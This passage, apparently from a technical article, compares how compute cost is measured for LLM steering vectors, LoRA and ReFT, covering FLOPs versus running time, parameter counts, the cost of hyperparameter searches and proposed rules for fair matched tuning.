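| Lifetime cost per query | Matches the decision a user has to make | Needs a forecast of queries and behaviours |

Schwartz and colleagues also considered carbon emissions, electricity use and running time. Emissions depend on the local power supply and can change from hour to hour, while electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. They recommended FLOPs because anyone can calculate them without a particular machine, but acknowledged that FLOPs don't measure memory use and vary with the implementation.

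A serious objection to FLOPs as a cost measure is that layers with equal FLOP counts can take very different times to run on the same hardware. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, timed such layers on a laptop graphics card. A layer with a matrix of width 12,800, applied to one input, took 6.4 milliseconds. A layer with a matrix of width 3,200, applied to 16 positions at once, took 0.45 milliseconds, about a fourteenth of the time. The second layer has a sixteenth as many weights and can process its positions in parallel.

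Prefill has the same advantage over decoding, because a server can process the 100 tokens of a steering prompt together. FLOP counts therefore overstate how long the prompt takes. If prefill handled tokens ten times as fast as the decoding in the sweep, the break-even point for a reprocessed prompt would move from 9,000 queries to about 80,000. Generating answers to all 32 questions in one batch would narrow this speed gap.

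Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, found that neither FLOPs nor parameter counts reliably predict running time. Splitting the matrices of ResNet-50, an image model, into low-rank factors reduced its FLOPs but made it slower. Removing its normalisation steps made it much faster with almost no change in FLOPs. However, time and FLOPs rose together when multiplying square matrices with a width of about 4,096 or more. FLOPs are therefore a reasonable guide to the running time of large-batch LLaMA-7B training, but a poor guide to that of the tiny edits that steering inserts. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics they tested can replace measuring time directly, though times from different papers are hard to compare.

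### What a parameter count can establish

A parameter count measures storage and also indicates how quickly a company can send a behaviour to customers' phones. At 10 megabits per second, the LoRA adapter takes about 90 seconds to download, and the vector takes less than a hundredth of a second.

The number of stored values also limits how much information a method can add to the model. A vector of 4,096 two-byte values holds at most 65,536 bits, however long it was trained. If it performs as well as a LoRA adapter with 900 million bits, the behaviour needed little new information, so the model must already have had most of the ability. This makes Sinii and colleagues' maths results interesting regardless of how much compute their training runs used.

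This argument needs the number of values stored, which for a contrastive vector is 4,096 and not zero.

The limit on information in the finished file doesn't limit the compute needed to produce it. In the worked example, choosing one of 110 configurations adds less than 7 bits to the file, since 2⁷ is 128. The sweep used to choose it takes 87% of the compute used to produce the vector, even if judging is assumed to take no compute. Even an exact parameter count doesn't reflect the sweep.

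Researchers also match two methods by parameter count to make comparisons fair. Dehghani and colleagues observe that this is common even when one of the models is much slower. For steering, matching parameter counts compares how well methods perform at a given file size, but it leaves their tuning budgets unmatched.

### Skill, failed runs and shared defaults

One objection to counting the search is that the number of trials depends on who runs it. An expert may find a good layer in five trials, while a beginner may need 100. Dodge and colleagues accept that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't help much if one has a better search space, and nobody can measure how much past experience went into choosing that space.

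It helps to publish the search space together with the trials, because a random search over stated ranges depends much less on skill than hand-tuning does. Another team can repeat the search and expect a similar curve. Expert knowledge still affects the choice of ranges, but readers can see those ranges. The curve does not measure the skill needed to write the code.

Unreported failed runs are harder to account for. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. They could partly reconstruct some of the missing searches. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, random search needed 55 trials and 18 GPU-days before its expected score matched the published one. A new user without the original team's experience might have to run that many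 trials, though the team itself may not have.

Dehghani and colleagues raise a related problem with claims that one method nearly matches another with a fraction of the training. The method that used more training may never have been tuned to use less, and it might achieve the same saving with a shorter training schedule or a higher learning rate.

Another objection is that good settings can be shared. Once someone has published a learning rate that works, later users can copy it, so including the original search in every user's total would count the same work many times. One setting that may be worth reusing is the default of three epochs for DeBERTaV3, a text classifier. Lourie and colleagues (2023) found weak evidence that keeping this default was better than tuning the number of epochs, after adjusting for compute.

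The lifetime formula counts a search once if its result is reused across behaviours, so the total depends on which settings transfer. Suppose a user wants 100 behaviours. LoRA on 128 examples takes about 321 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs in total if the user searches for a learning rate once and reuses it, as AxBench did across its concepts. Steering vectors take 1,394 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs if the user repeats the 110-configuration sweep for every behaviour. That falls to about 244 × 10¹⁵ if one layer suits all the behaviours and only the strength needs choosing, from five values. The lower figure may be optimistic, because the best layer varied widely between concepts in Robertson and colleagues' experiments.

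Defaults also favour established methods. Many people have tuned LoRA, and a newcomer to ReFT or steering inherits less tuning knowledge. Dehghani and colleagues warn that methods that seem to train faster attract more users, who then optimise them further, and that research can get stuck on these methods. A comparison that leaves out the work behind existing defaults measures the resources a user would need today. To judge the methods themselves, a researcher would have to repeat the hyperparameter search for each one over comparably wide ranges.

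### Rules for matched tuning

Dodge and colleagues give a rule for comparing scores from searches with unequal budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget wouldn't change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. LoReFT's commonsense lead over copied LoRA scores may be an example of the second case. Agbaria's results add a small exception to the first case, since a longer search can sometimes end with a worse configuration.

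Where researchers can run all the methods themselves, the following practices would make the comparison fairer:

- Match the tuning budgets in FLOPs or GPU-hours, counting generation and judging, and report the number of trials as well.
- Give each method its own search ranges, and widen a range if the best value lies at its edge. The learning rates shared by vectors and LoRA in the RePS experiments on Gemma 2 show why equal ranges may not be fair.
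- Publish the ranges, the way of choosing trials, the rule for picking the winner and all the validation scores, so that others can draw the budget curve.
- Choose settings on one set of questions and report scores on another.
- Report the shared cost separately from the cost of each new behaviour, and include parameters that training used and then discarded.
- Log the total compute of the project, with failed and preliminary runs, even if nobody can assign each run to a method.
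- Give the serving set-up, including whether prompts reuse their cache and whether LoRA is merged.

Most of this requires no extra experiments. Dodge and colleagues designed their curve so that researchers could calculate it from runs they already had, and logging GPU-hours takes almost no effort. Matching the budgets takes the most compute, because researchers have to run a new search for every baseline instead of copying its score.
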